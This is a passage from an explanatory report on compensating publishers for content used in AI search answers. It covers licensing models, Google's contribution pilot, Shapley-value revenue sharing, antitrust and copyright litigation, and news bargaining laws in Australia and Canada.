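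Smaller publishers did not clearly lose visits. In the Semrush data, the estimated change was −3.4% for news sites ranked 51st to 100th and +1.7% for those ranked 101st to 500th, and neither differed significantly from zero. Traffic estimates for small sites are less accurate, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

The study provides no evidence that publishers gained readers by blocking AI crawlers, at least while their rivals' articles remained available. It is weaker evidence about Google's opt-out, because people who ask a chatbot about the news may never see a list of links, while those who see an AI Overview can still scroll down to a publisher's ordinary listing. But Google's AI answers send publishers far more visitors than chatbots did in 2023, so a publisher that opts out has more clicks to lose immediately.

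## Licences, usage fees and revenue shares agreed by contract

Publishers that opt out of AI answers usually lose clicks, so many would rather stay in and be paid. A contract can set the payment as a fixed fee, a fee for each page a crawler fetches, a fee each time an answer uses a page, or a share of revenue. The choice determines what the two sides have to measure and who loses if their expectations turn out to be wrong.

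| Payment | What must be measured | Main risk to the publisher | Main risk to the AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | Nothing after signing | The company uses the content more than expected | The company uses it less than expected |
| Fee per crawl | Pages fetched | One fetch supplies thousands of answers | It pays for pages that no answer uses |
| Fee per use | Which pages each answer drew on | Few answers use its pages | Answers cost more than they earn |
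| Revenue share | Use of each page, and revenue from answers | Answers earn little | Small, because payments fall with revenue |

### Fixed fees

The largest known payments have been fixed fees. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI in 2024, reportedly worth more than $250 million. Reddit's agreement with Google was reportedly worth about $60 million a year. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google has avoided paying news publishers lump sums of this size.

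Google does pay many news publishers under other programmes. Erickson, in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, lists three:

- The News AI pilot includes more than 200 publications worldwide.
- Extended News Previews pays more than 5,500 European publications for showing their content in Search, including in AI answers.
- Google News Showcase pays more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries.

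The same newspaper can belong to several of these arrangements, so the numbers can't be added together. Much of the money also pays for things other than AI answers in Search. Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* describes tests of AI summaries and audio briefings in Google News, and reports that the Associated Press and other agencies supply real-time information to the Gemini app. The News AI pilot has grown since Google announced its first payments in December 2025. Tobitt's *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers* (2026) reports that the Financial Times joined in February, when Google made that promise. MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) covered a further expansion in October.

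Google has not published what it pays under these deals. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, understands that Google offers them on take-it-or-leave-it terms and that they include non-disclosure agreements and promises not to sue. The secrecy makes it hard for other publishers to judge whether an offer is fair. Even a leaked price would not show what the content alone is worth to Google, because part of the fee may be for the promise not to sue.

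PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* relays a June 2026 report, based on one unnamed source, that publishers who join the pilot must also give Google broad rights over how it uses their content.

#### Whether the deals prevent publishers from opting out

Google reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews, according to a July 2026 article by Tobitt. On that account, a publisher can still opt out but loses the fee. The article also carried the line that new Google deals mean publishers "can't opt out of AI indexing", but its text doesn't go that far. The contracts are secret, so outsiders can't check whether any of them bans opting out. One major publisher that planned to sign told Press Gazette that it could leave with 90 days' notice, so a ban in that contract would not bind it for long.

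Few publishers would gain clicks by opting out alone, but a large newspaper might accept losing some clicks for a while to get a better price, especially if others opted out at the same time. A fee that stops when a publisher opts out makes this more expensive. But the publisher that planned to sign described the deal as a way to offset traffic it was already losing to AI Overviews, and by that reasoning any fee is better than none.

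### Fees per crawl

Cloudflare began a private test of a system called pay per crawl in July 2025. A publisher sets one price for its whole site and chooses, for each AI crawler, whether to let it in free, charge it or block it. When a crawler that must pay requests a page, the server replies with the price and the code 402, which means "payment required". The crawler can then repeat the request with an agreement to pay. It can also include a maximum price in its first request, and it gets the page at once if the publisher's price is no higher. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's owner and passes the money to the publisher.

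This system is easy to audit, because every request passes through Cloudflare. However, the number of fetches is a poor measure of how much an AI company uses a page. Suppose a company pays 1 cent per fetch, fetches the gardening site's guide to weeds ten times in a month, and uses it in 10,000 answers. The site earns 10 cents. If it would have ranked first and its clicks fall from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, it loses 1,100 visits. At 2 cents each, those visits are worth $22, not counting any it gains from its link in the answer. To cover that loss, the company would have to pay $2.20 per fetch.

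At that price, the company would probably keep its copy for longer and fetch the page less often. A contract would therefore also need to limit how long a copy may be used. Even a low price could help by discouraging crawlers from repeatedly fetching unchanged pages.

Pay per crawl is least useful against Google, because a site that charged Googlebot would lose most of its search visibility if Google refused to pay. It works better with AI companies that don't run the search engine a site depends on.

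Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard that gives publishers a common way to state their terms. A line in robots.txt points crawlers to a file that lists the permitted uses and their price. The publisher can ask for a fee per crawl, a fee per use in an answer, a subscription, or just credit. RSL first appeared in September 2025, and version 1.0 followed in December. Early supporters included Reddit, Yahoo and People Inc., a large American magazine publisher.

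A publisher can state a price in its RSL file, but a crawler can ignore the file unless a service such as Cloudflare blocks the crawler or a court enforces the terms. A related organisation, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate for many publishers together, much as music rights societies do for songwriters. This could help sites with little bargaining power, but only if AI companies agree to negotiate with the collective.

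### Fees per use

Under a fee per use, a page that supplies 10,000 answers earns more than one that supplies ten, regardless of how often crawlers fetch them. In Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, which opened in February 2026, AI companies license content to ground their answers and pay according to use. Publishers set their own terms and receive reports on how buyers use their content, which they can use when setting prices. Microsoft designed the marketplace with publishers including the Associated Press, Condé Nast, Hearst and People Inc., and Yahoo was an early buyer.

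A marketplace can raise prices if several buyers want the same pages. It has less effect on payments for AI answers in search while Google sets the terms on which it pays.

#### Google's contribution pilot

Google's own scheme of this kind is the AI contribution pilot, which observers first noticed in Search Console in April 2026. Schwartz (2026) reproduces Google's help document for it in *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI*. A publisher accepts the terms in Search Console and accrues earnings when its pages contribute "significantly" to responses in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini app. Search Console shows a history of earnings and payments. Tax can reduce the amount that reaches the publisher's bank, and some countries have a minimum payment. The publisher can cancel at any time.

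According to the help document, the pilot pays for a page only if it influences the response while the model is generating it. Google pays nothing if it uses the page afterwards to confirm a fact or adds a link to it. A site could therefore be cited in thousands of AI answers, with an impression in Search Console for each, and receive no money.

About 100 publishers were taking part in late September, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. The known payments come from people familiar with the pilot:

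| Participant | Payment |
|---|---|
| A publisher that joined early | More than $1 million a year |
| A publisher that joined a few months before the report | $50,000–$60,000 in total |
| Some smaller sites | Less than $1,000 over several months |

For several small and midsize sites, the payments came to less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. The headline of Schwartz (2026), *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, wrongly applies that figure to every participant, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*. The Information reported that the payment to the top earner was a larger part of that publisher's business. If $1 million were 0.1% of the publisher's advertising revenue, that revenue would be $1 billion.

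Sites about subjects such as anime and gaming tend to earn more. *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes these as topics with strong niche interest and less competing coverage. This pattern would be expected if Google paid for what each page adds, but Google has not published its formula, and a few examples are not enough to work it out. It is also unclear whether Google pays a set price for each contribution or divides up a fixed sum. Some participants said they had no idea how Google calculated their payments, which changed from month to month without explanation.

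Google told Digiday that the scheme was an early-stage pilot to learn how best to reward high-quality content. Critics called it a legal fig leaf. The scheme has appealed more to small and midsize publishers than to large ones, and Rijo writes that several large publishers have declined to join because they hope for a better offer. Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026) quotes one participating executive who wanted more transparency but hoped that Google was setting a precedent for paying publishers directly.

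That hope has some basis. In October 2024, Google said it would not share advertising revenue with the publishers it cited in AI Overviews, as Fortune (2024) reported. With the pilot, Google concedes that some uses of a page in an answer deserve payment. However, Google decides which uses count and what they are worth, and participants cannot check either decision.

### How a revenue share works

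Perplexity began sharing advertising revenue with publishers in July 2024. Publishers were to receive a share when an answer that cited them earned money from an ad, so their income from the arrangement depended on Perplexity's ad sales. In October 2025, Perplexity stopped accepting new advertisers. By then it had announced Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription that gives publishers 80% of the revenue. Perplexity initially set aside $42.5 million. It pays publishers for visits from people, for citations in answers, and for tasks that its AI agent performs using their pages.

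ProRata, which runs an AI search service called Gist, promises half of its revenue to publishers as a group. Its software estimates what percentage of each answer came from each source and divides the publishers' half accordingly. Tobitt reports that in June 2026 ProRata sponsored the panel that urged publishers to use Google's opt-out. ProRata has a commercial interest in that advice, because publishers that withhold their pages from Google may be more willing to license them elsewhere.

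These schemes can all be described by one formula:

**payment to site i = rate × revenue base × (weight of i ÷ sum of all weights)**

The rate is the fraction of the revenue base that goes to publishers, and the weights determine each publisher's share of that money.

Suppose 1,000 AI answers about lawn care bring in $20 of advertising revenue, and publishers divide 25% of it, or $5. Each answer draws on a university's weedkiller trial, a gardening blog and a forum. The university supplied most of the advice, but each answer links to it only once.

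| Site | Links in each answer | Payment by citations | Estimated contribution | Payment by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 1 | $1.00 | 70% | $3.50 |
| Blog | 2 | $2.00 | 20% | $1.00 |
| Forum | 2 | $2.00 | 10% | $0.50 |
| Total | 5 | $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 |

The university earns three and a half times as much under one weighting as under the other. At 2 cents per visit, publishers as a group would lose $4.60 on these answers, slightly less than the pool. Even so, a site can lose money if its weight is small compared with its lost visits, and a site gets nothing if it lost visits to an answer that didn't use its content.

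### The rate and the revenue base

A high revenue share can produce little money if the revenue it applies to is small. Perplexity's 80% share is higher than ProRata's 50%, but 80% of $10 million is $8 million, while 1% of US search advertising revenue in 2024 would be about $1 billion.

Choosing the base is especially hard for Google because it does not sell AI answers separately. If the base is all ad revenue from pages with AI answers, publishers in the example get $5. If the base is only the extra revenue that the answers bring in, publishers might get almost nothing, since hiding the answers left ad clicks unchanged in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

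Neither base is obviously right. The first gives publishers a share of money that Google would have earned anyway, and the second leaves out whatever Google gains by keeping people from moving to ChatGPT. The two sides could compromise on terms such as a low rate on all search advertising, which would at least be easy to audit.

Subscription revenue doesn't have to be matched to particular ads, but it still has to be divided among answers. Each Comet Plus subscription puts $4 a month into the publishers' pool. If the whole amount went to answers, publishers would get $20 per thousand answers from a subscriber who read 200 a month, but only $2 per thousand from one who read 2,000. A publisher whose readers use the service heavily could therefore lose more visits without earning more.

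### Measuring what each site contributed

A revenue share weighted by citations is the easiest to check, because anyone can count the links. But a link may have been added after the text was written, and a page that shaped the text may have no link and so would be paid nothing. The AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contained claims that none of the cited pages addressed. Some of these claims may have come from uncited pages, others from the model's training or its mistakes.

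Paying by contribution, as Google and ProRata say they do, is fairer in principle. One way to measure contribution is to compare the wording of the answer with that of each page. This catches close paraphrases, but it can favour a blog that words a fact much as the model does over the university that discovered it. Another is to remove one page, generate the answer again and see how much worse it gets. This measures a page's effect directly, but it fails when several sites report the same fact, because the answer can still draw on the others.

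Suppose a blog and a magazine both give the same advice on mowing, and a third site has tested weedkillers. The advice adds 60 points to the answer's value, and the test results add 40. Removing either the blog or the magazine changes nothing, because the other still supplies the advice. The method would therefore give both a weight of zero and pay the whole pool to the test site, even though the advice makes up more than half of the answer's value.

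#### Shapley values

Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this problem by adding the sites one at a time in every possible order:

**weight of i = average over all orders of (value with i and the sites before it − value with only the sites before it)**

The table shows how much each site adds in the six possible orders.

| Order | Blog | Magazine | Test site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog, magazine, test site | 60 | 0 | 40 |
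| Blog, test site, magazine | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Magazine, blog, test site | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Magazine, test site, blog | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Test site, blog, magazine | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Test site, magazine, blog | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 40 |

The blog and the magazine share the credit for the advice, and the weights add up to the answer's full value of 100. From a pool of $5, the blog and the magazine would get $1.50 each and the test site $2. In the earlier example, ten interchangeable gardening sites together added 60 to the value of Google's answers. Each would have a Shapley value of 6, although removing a single site lowers the value of the answers by only 1. Shapley weights therefore reflect what the sites add as a group, but the group doesn't gain any power to demand payment from them.

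The main drawback of these weights is the amount of computation they need. With *n* sources, the system has to generate and score an answer for each of 2ⁿ possible combinations. Eight sources, the median number of links that Xu and colleagues counted, need 256 answers. Twenty sources need more than a million. Google could reduce the work by testing a random selection of the orders in which sources can be added, or by calculating the weights for only a sample of answers. If it did the full calculation for one answer in 10,000, with eight sources each, it would have to generate about 2.6% more answers. A sample like this would work well for a site that appears in millions of answers, but it might miss a small site.

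The calculation also needs a score for the quality of each answer, and the contract would have to specify who sets it. Google could score answers by accuracy, by whether people search again, or by another model's rating, and the choice would affect which sites get paid. The model may also be able to give the mowing advice from its training alone. The answer would then be nearly as good without the blog or the magazine, so both would get low weights, even if the model learned the advice from their pages. Publishers paid only for grounding can therefore earn less as the model learns more.

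#### Copies and pages written to collect payments

Shapley values give an original report and a copy of it equal credit. Suppose a newspaper spends a month on an investigation worth 60 points to an answer. If one rival rewrites it, the newspaper and the rival each get 30. If the rival publishes its version on two sites, each of the three pages gets 20, so the rival collects 40 and the newspaper 20. Anyone who can produce copies cheaply can take most of the newspaper's payment.

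Crediting only the first page to report a fact would protect the newspaper, but publication dates are easy to falsify, and the first report isn't always the original work. A local paper might uncover a story but publish it minutes after a larger site does. The search engine could instead group pages that contain the same information, assign the group one weight, and give more of that weight to sites with evidence of their own reporting. Someone would have to judge that evidence, so the division would be less mechanical than the formula suggests.

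Payments can also change what people write. According to Schwartz, some participants in Google's pilot see it as a chance to learn what content Google's AI favours and adapt theirs to match. Readers would benefit if a gardening site tested a weedkiller that nobody had tested before, but not if it used a language model to generate thousands of pages answering slightly different questions. If such a page costs 1 cent to make and earns 2 cents, publishers could keep adding pages until each earned too little to be worth making, and much of the pool would go to people who added nothing.

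Google's secrecy about its formula makes this kind of manipulation harder, just as secrecy about its ranking systems does. But it also prevents honest publishers from checking their payments or planning around them. An independent auditor could resolve much of this conflict by examining the formula and a sample of answers without publishing either.

### How much the contracts make up for lost traffic

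The only published comparison with revenue, less than 0.1% of advertising income for several small and midsize sites, is far below what such sites probably lose. Suppose a site would get a fifth of its page views from Google if there were no AI Overviews, and that the overviews remove 17% of those, the middle of the range from Agarwal and Sen's experiment. If every page view earns the same, its advertising revenue falls by

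**0.20 × 0.17 = 3.4%**

A payment of 0.1% would cover about 3% of that loss. A site that depends on Google for 60% of its page views would lose about 10%, and the payment would cover only about 1% of the loss.

The publisher that earns more than $1 million a year may do much better. At 2 cents per visit, $1 million makes up for 50 million lost visits. Whether that covers its losses depends on its size, which the reports don't give. Not all 100 participating publishers earn $1 million, but even if they did, Google would pay only $100 million a year. Lost clicks would cost websites about $450 million a year for every 100 million people who search as much as the participants in the experiment did.

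Most of the money from fixed fees goes to companies that have unique material (Reddit, for example), a well-known name or the means to sue. These contracts pay the site's owner, so the people who wrote Reddit's posts don't share in its licence fee. Wikipedia can't charge for its text, because anyone may reuse it under its free licence. The Wikimedia Foundation instead sells fast, reliable delivery of the text through Wikimedia Enterprise, and Google has been a customer since 2022.

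Small sites without a deal have the fewest options. They can join a marketplace or publish their prices through RSL, but neither obliges Google to buy. Small sites have also lost the largest share of their search traffic, so they need the income most, but they are often the easiest for an AI company to replace.

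## Payment or limits imposed by courts, regulators and legislatures

Google chooses which publishers it pays for AI answers and mostly sets the terms. Publishers that want more have turned to competition law, copyright law and laws that make platforms pay for news. By December 2026 an American judge had dismissed the main competition claims, and the European Commission was still investigating. Copyright protects a page's wording but not its facts, so it offers limited help against summaries. The payment laws have brought publishers money, but legislators wrote most of them with links and extracts in mind.

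### The competition claim

Competition law allows a company to be dominant but forbids certain ways of using that dominance. The publishers argue that Google lets a site appear in search only if the site also supplies content for AI answers. Lawyers call this reciprocal dealing, in which a company that controls something others need provides it only to those who give something in return. CJR identifies this as a key argument in the suits by Penske Media and by Chegg, which sells study help to students.

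Suppose, using invented numbers, that a newspaper earns $100,000 a year from visitors Google sends, and that search engines in a competitive market would pay it $20,000 a year to use its articles in AI answers. If Google lists only sites that supply their content for free, the newspaper will give up the $20,000 to keep the $100,000, and under the publishers' theory the lost $20,000 is the harm.

To win in an American court, a publisher must show that Google imposed such a condition and that the condition harmed competition in some market, not just the publisher.

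### The American suits

Chegg sued Google in February 2025, and its shares lost a third of their value, as Fortune (2025) reported. Penske sued in September. Two small newspaper publishers, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, already had a case against Google from 2023. All three suits went to Amit Mehta, the federal judge in Washington who had ruled in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

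In response to the claims, Google said it had never made an agreement with Penske or Chegg, according to Whitford (2025), in *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*. In a motion described in Law360's *PENSKE MEDIA CORPORATION et al v. GOOGLE LLC et al*, it also called its conduct a lawful "refusal to deal" on Penske's preferred terms. This was a strong defence because American law gives even monopolists wide freedom to choose their terms of business. MLex's *Google files reply for dismissing Chegg's US antitrust claims over AI answers* (2025) reports Google's further argument that Chegg neither buys search services from Google nor competes with it in search, and so could not have suffered an injury in that market.

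Google also called AI Overviews a "product improvement" at a court hearing, according to Jason Kint, head of the trade body Digital Content Next, whose account appeared in Search Engine Journal. Kint thought the judge did not seem receptive to Google's view, but the rulings favored Google.

Mehta dismissed the newspapers' case on 20 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Judge dismisses newspaper publishers' antitrust case against Google*. Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Publishers’ AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google* (2026) reports that he found the publishers were not in the market for general search services and had not shown that AI Overviews or the Gemini chatbot were separate products from search. The second finding defeated their claim of tying, which means making customers take one product to get another.

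On 30 September 2026, Mehta dismissed the Chegg and Penske suits too. 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, summarises the grounds:

| Claim | What the publisher had to show | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal dealing | An agreement to exchange content for search traffic | Rejected, because the complaints showed no agreement |
| Tying | Two separate products, one available only with the other | Rejected, because they did not show separate products |
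| Attempted monopolisation | A clearly defined market that Google was trying to take over | Rejected, because they defined the market too vaguely |
| Claims under state law | Varies by claim | Ended without a ruling on their merits |

The judge who dismissed Penske Media's lawsuit against Google accepted that publishers expected Google to send them traffic. "But an expectation is not an agreement," he wrote (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). He added that this is simply how a general search engine works. The claim that Google broke a bargain with publishers is therefore a moral argument that this court would not enforce. A search engine that publishes one policy for everybody may be harder to sue under this theory than one that signs contracts with individual sites.

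The finding that AI answers and search are one product is easier to dispute. AI Mode has its own tab, and the opt-out shows that Google can technically separate the two. But American courts usually ask whether customers want the products separately, and few people search Google to get an AI Overview without the results beneath it.

These rulings came before any trial, when a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. The decisions therefore do not find that AI Overviews leave traffic unharmed. Courier-Herald's *Publishers lose Google case, for now* quotes Mehta as writing in the March ruling that Google's free use of news "self-evidently benefits Google and harms online news sites". Publishers have welcomed that sentence, but it was written under the same assumption, and no court has tested it against evidence.

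Agarwal and Sen's experiment could supply some of that evidence in a future case, but it would not have changed the outcome of these suits, which failed for other reasons. Agarwal and Sen say their study does not address market definition or exclusionary conduct and does not establish a breach of competition law.

*Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers, but that competition law could not replace legislation on the economic harm innovation may cause. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that he thought Congress or regulators were better placed to act. Penske and Chegg could appeal, and they could also bring their state-law claims, such as unjust enrichment, in state courts because Mehta did not decide them.

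### What the search monopoly remedies decided

The American government's case against Google, which led to the monopoly ruling of 2024, is separate from the publishers' suits. That ruling concerned the billions of dollars Google paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers. When the court considered remedies, the Justice Department and a group of states asked it, among other things, to require Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI products without leaving search.

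The US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the proposal on 2 September 2025. Its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) gave publishers neither an opt-out nor a right to payment. The proposal had only a loose connection to the conduct the court had found illegal, because Google's contracts with phone makers did not govern how the company used web pages.

The remedies may still help publishers indirectly. They bar Google from exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine and Gemini, and require it to share some search data with rivals. If more companies competed to answer people's questions, a publisher would have more possible buyers for its content and depend less on Google for visits.

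The effect will probably be small in the near term. The Knight-Georgetown Institute explains that the judge let Google keep paying to be the default search engine partly because he expected AI companies to put competitive pressure on it. He is prepared to reconsider a ban on these payments if competition does not recover. He also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system. A former Google employee quoted in AdExchanger's *Judge Mehta's Remedies For Google's Search Monopoly Won't Cure What Ails Publishers* doubted that the remedy would materially reduce Google's power soon.

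Both sides have appealed. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. Google wants the appeal court to throw out the monopoly verdict itself, arguing that it won its position by "competition on the merits", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If Google succeeds, publishers will lose a finding of market power that they could otherwise use in their own suits.

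### The European investigation

The European Commission opened a formal competition investigation into Google on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up access to search. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train its models while it bars rival developers from doing the same.

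The theory resembles Penske's, but the legal test is different. Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids a dominant company from imposing unfair prices or other unfair trading conditions. The Commission can therefore act against terms that Google sets by itself, so its case need not fail for lack of an agreement, as the claim in Washington did. It must still show that Google is dominant and that its terms are unfair. To show unfairness, it needs some idea of what fair terms would be, and few comparable prices are public.

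Google's new opt-out has complicated the case. The Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about it, with replies due on 28 August 2026. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the replies may determine whether the opt-out is enough. Publishers could reply that they usually lose clicks when they opt out. Google may have dealt with most of the main abuse if the Commission considers that to be a lack of choice, but if the Commission considers it a lack of payment, the opt-out helps only if it enables publishers to negotiate a price.

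Google introduced AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, later than in many other European countries. In October, five French groups representing magazines, the trade press and online publishers complained to the Commission and submitted evidence from the launch, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). The complaint also covers AI Mode, according to *Google AI Overview* (Burnod, 2026).

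The French launch would suit a cross-country comparison like the one in the Wikipedia study. French traffic figures alone would be much weaker evidence, because many French readers go on holiday in August.

#### What a European decision could bring

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in about $400 billion in 2025, so a fine could reach about $40 billion, although the Commission's past fines on Google have been far smaller. The money would go to the EU budget. Publishers would benefit from the orders that came with a fine, or by suing for damages in national courts, which would have to accept the Commission's finding that Google broke the law.

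Google's earlier dispute over shopping searches shows how long that can take. The Commission opened its investigation in 2010, fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service, and won the final appeal in 2024. In November 2025, fifteen years after the investigation began, a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million in damages to Idealo, a price-comparison site owned by Axel Springer, and Google could still appeal. A newspaper that has lost half its search traffic in two years can't wait that long. The Commission can order temporary measures during an investigation or accept binding promises from the company, and either would be faster.

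A newer EU law, the Digital Markets Act, bars the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than those of others. On 23 July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) found that Google broke this rule by favouring its own shopping, flight, train and lodging services, among others, in Search.

Agarwal and Sen suggest that AI Overviews may raise the same concern, because Google makes them itself and places them in the most prominent position on the page. Whether the rule applies may depend on whether an AI Overview is a distinct service or just part of search, the same issue on which the American tying claims failed. If the rule did apply, the natural remedy would be to change the page so that it no longer put publishers' links at a disadvantage. Publishers would regain some visits but would not receive payment.

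### What copyright protects

Copyright lets an author control the copying of a text's expression, which includes its wording and, to some extent, its selection and arrangement of material. It does not protect facts or ideas. If the gardening site writes that mowing at 8 centimetres shades out weeds, anyone may repeat the advice in their own words. An AI answer that also follows the article's unusual structure and borrows its phrases is more likely to infringe.

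This distinction limits what publishers can gain from proving that AI answers replace visits. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), an American appeal court considered whether Google could scan books and show short extracts. The judges gave the example of a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio and finds the year in an extract. The author may lose a reader, but only because the extract supplied a fact, which the author does not own. By the same reasoning, an AI answer that takes only facts from a page could replace every visit to it without infringing its copyright.

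Lost sales matter more when the copier takes protected expression. American courts then ask whether the copying was fair use, weighing its purpose, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), *The Nation* had published about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir. *Time*, which had bought the right to print an extract first, cancelled its deal and withheld $12,500. The Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation*, giving great weight to that loss even though the passages were a tiny part of the book.

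Courts have applied these ideas to earlier services that shortened news articles. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), an appeal court held that most of the English abstracts of Japanese business news at issue infringed copyright because they closely followed the structure and wording of the original articles. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a New York judge rejected a fair-use defence by a company that sold extracts from news stories. Its clients clicked through to fewer than one in a thousand of the articles, which helped to show that the service was a substitute for the articles rather than a way to find them. That finding would help publishers challenge AI answers whose links few people click, although language models usually rephrase text and Meltwater copied it word for word.

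Combining sources weakens copyright claims further. If an answer about weeds takes two sentences' worth of information from each of eight sites, it may not closely resemble any of them. A claim is stronger when an answer condenses a single entire article, such as a newspaper investigation.

European law also protects expression rather than facts, but it has no general fair-use defence. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that 11 words of a news article could be protected if they express the author's own creativity. Copying short phrases may therefore be riskier for Google in Europe, while fully paraphrasing the facts remains lawful in both places.

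### Claims over answers and claims over training

A publisher can object to copying when a company trains a model on the publisher's pages, when a search engine feeds a page to the model to ground an answer, and when the model produces text that resembles the page. Each claim requires different evidence.

Training involves copying whole works, so disputes are usually over whether the copying was lawful. In June 2025, two judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, although one of them warned that such training would often be unlawful if authors proved harm to their market. In September 2026, the Third Circuit appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a rival search tool. Abu-Fadel notes that this case did not involve Google. The court also distinguished Ross's tool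 from generative AI, so the ruling does not settle whether Google may train a chatbot on news articles.

A copyright claim over the finished answer does not depend on what happened in training, because the court can compare the answer with the article. The most relevant American ruling is *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. A group of publishers, including Condé Nast and The Atlantic, sued the AI company Cohere over word-for-word copies of their articles and over what they called "substitutive summaries". Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that they conveyed only facts. In November 2025 the judge declined, because the examples in the complaint could be read as following the articles' expression closely enough to infringe. The publishers still had to prove infringement, but the ruling shows that paraphrasing an article does not automatically protect an AI company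 from a copyright claim.

In the same month, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known songs almost word for word in response to simple requests. The court held that both the model's memorisation of the lyrics and its output infringed copyright, and that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for the output. The ruling is less helpful to a gardening site, because gardening advice, unlike lyrics, is still useful when rephrased.

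Grounding falls between the two. The system must copy a page's text to use it, even if nothing recognisable reaches the reader, so a publisher could object to the copy itself. Google can argue that it had permission. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a Nevada court ruled that a writer had implicitly allowed Google to show stored copies of his pages because he knew how to prevent it with a tag but hadn't. Google's new opt-out could strengthen this defence against sites that don't use it, but it could also strengthen the claims of sites that opt out if Google keeps using their pages.

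Copyright suits also favour large publishers. An American publisher must register its work before suing. If it registers too late, it must prove its actual loss and cannot claim statutory damages of up to $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. An AI answer can change each time someone asks, so the publisher also has to save examples that resemble its articles. A newspaper group can pay lawyers and technicians to do this for thousands of articles, but most bloggers cannot.

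### Australia's bargaining code

The payment laws avoid many of these difficulties because a publisher does not have to prove infringement or an abuse of power. But they raise the problem of setting a price.

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, in force since March 2021, uses final-offer arbitration. If a platform and a news business can't agree, each submits one offer and a panel must normally choose between them. If a publisher asks for A$30 million, the platform offers A$10 million, and the panel thinks A$18 million is fair, the panel will choose A$10 million because it is closer. The publisher would have done better to ask for A$24 million, so both sides have a reason to make moderate offers.

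The procedure applies only to platforms that the government formally designates, and the government designated none. Google and Meta signed deals to avoid designation. Rod Sims, the regulator who designed the code, estimated that the deals were worth more than A$200 million a year. The companies kept the individual prices secret, and the code never produced a public ruling on what news is worth.

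The threat depended on platforms wanting to carry news. Facebook removed news from its Australian service for about a week in February 2021, while parliament was debating the law. In March 2024, Meta announced that it would not renew its deals, reportedly worth about A$70 million a year, and it could escape the code by removing news permanently.

The government responded in December 2024 by announcing the News Bargaining Incentive, a charge on large search and social media companies. The charge applies whether or not they carry news, so a company can't avoid it by removing news, but can reduce it by paying publishers. If the charge were A$60 million and each dollar paid to publishers cancelled A$1.50 of it, deals worth A$40 million would remove the charge and leave the company A$20 million better off than if it had paid the government.

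The original code covers services that reproduce, extract from or link to news, which could include AI answers in search. No arbitrator has considered whether it does, because no company has been designated. The question does not arise under the incentive, because the charge depends on a company's revenue and not on how it uses articles. A search company would owe the same amount whether it showed links or an AI answer, but publishers would receive no more if AI answers reduced their traffic.

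### Canada's Online News Act

Canada passed a similar law in June 2023 and applied it directly to large platforms. In August, Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. A year later, researchers at the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian academic project, found that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two services. Small local outlets suffered most, since many had relied on Facebook to reach readers.

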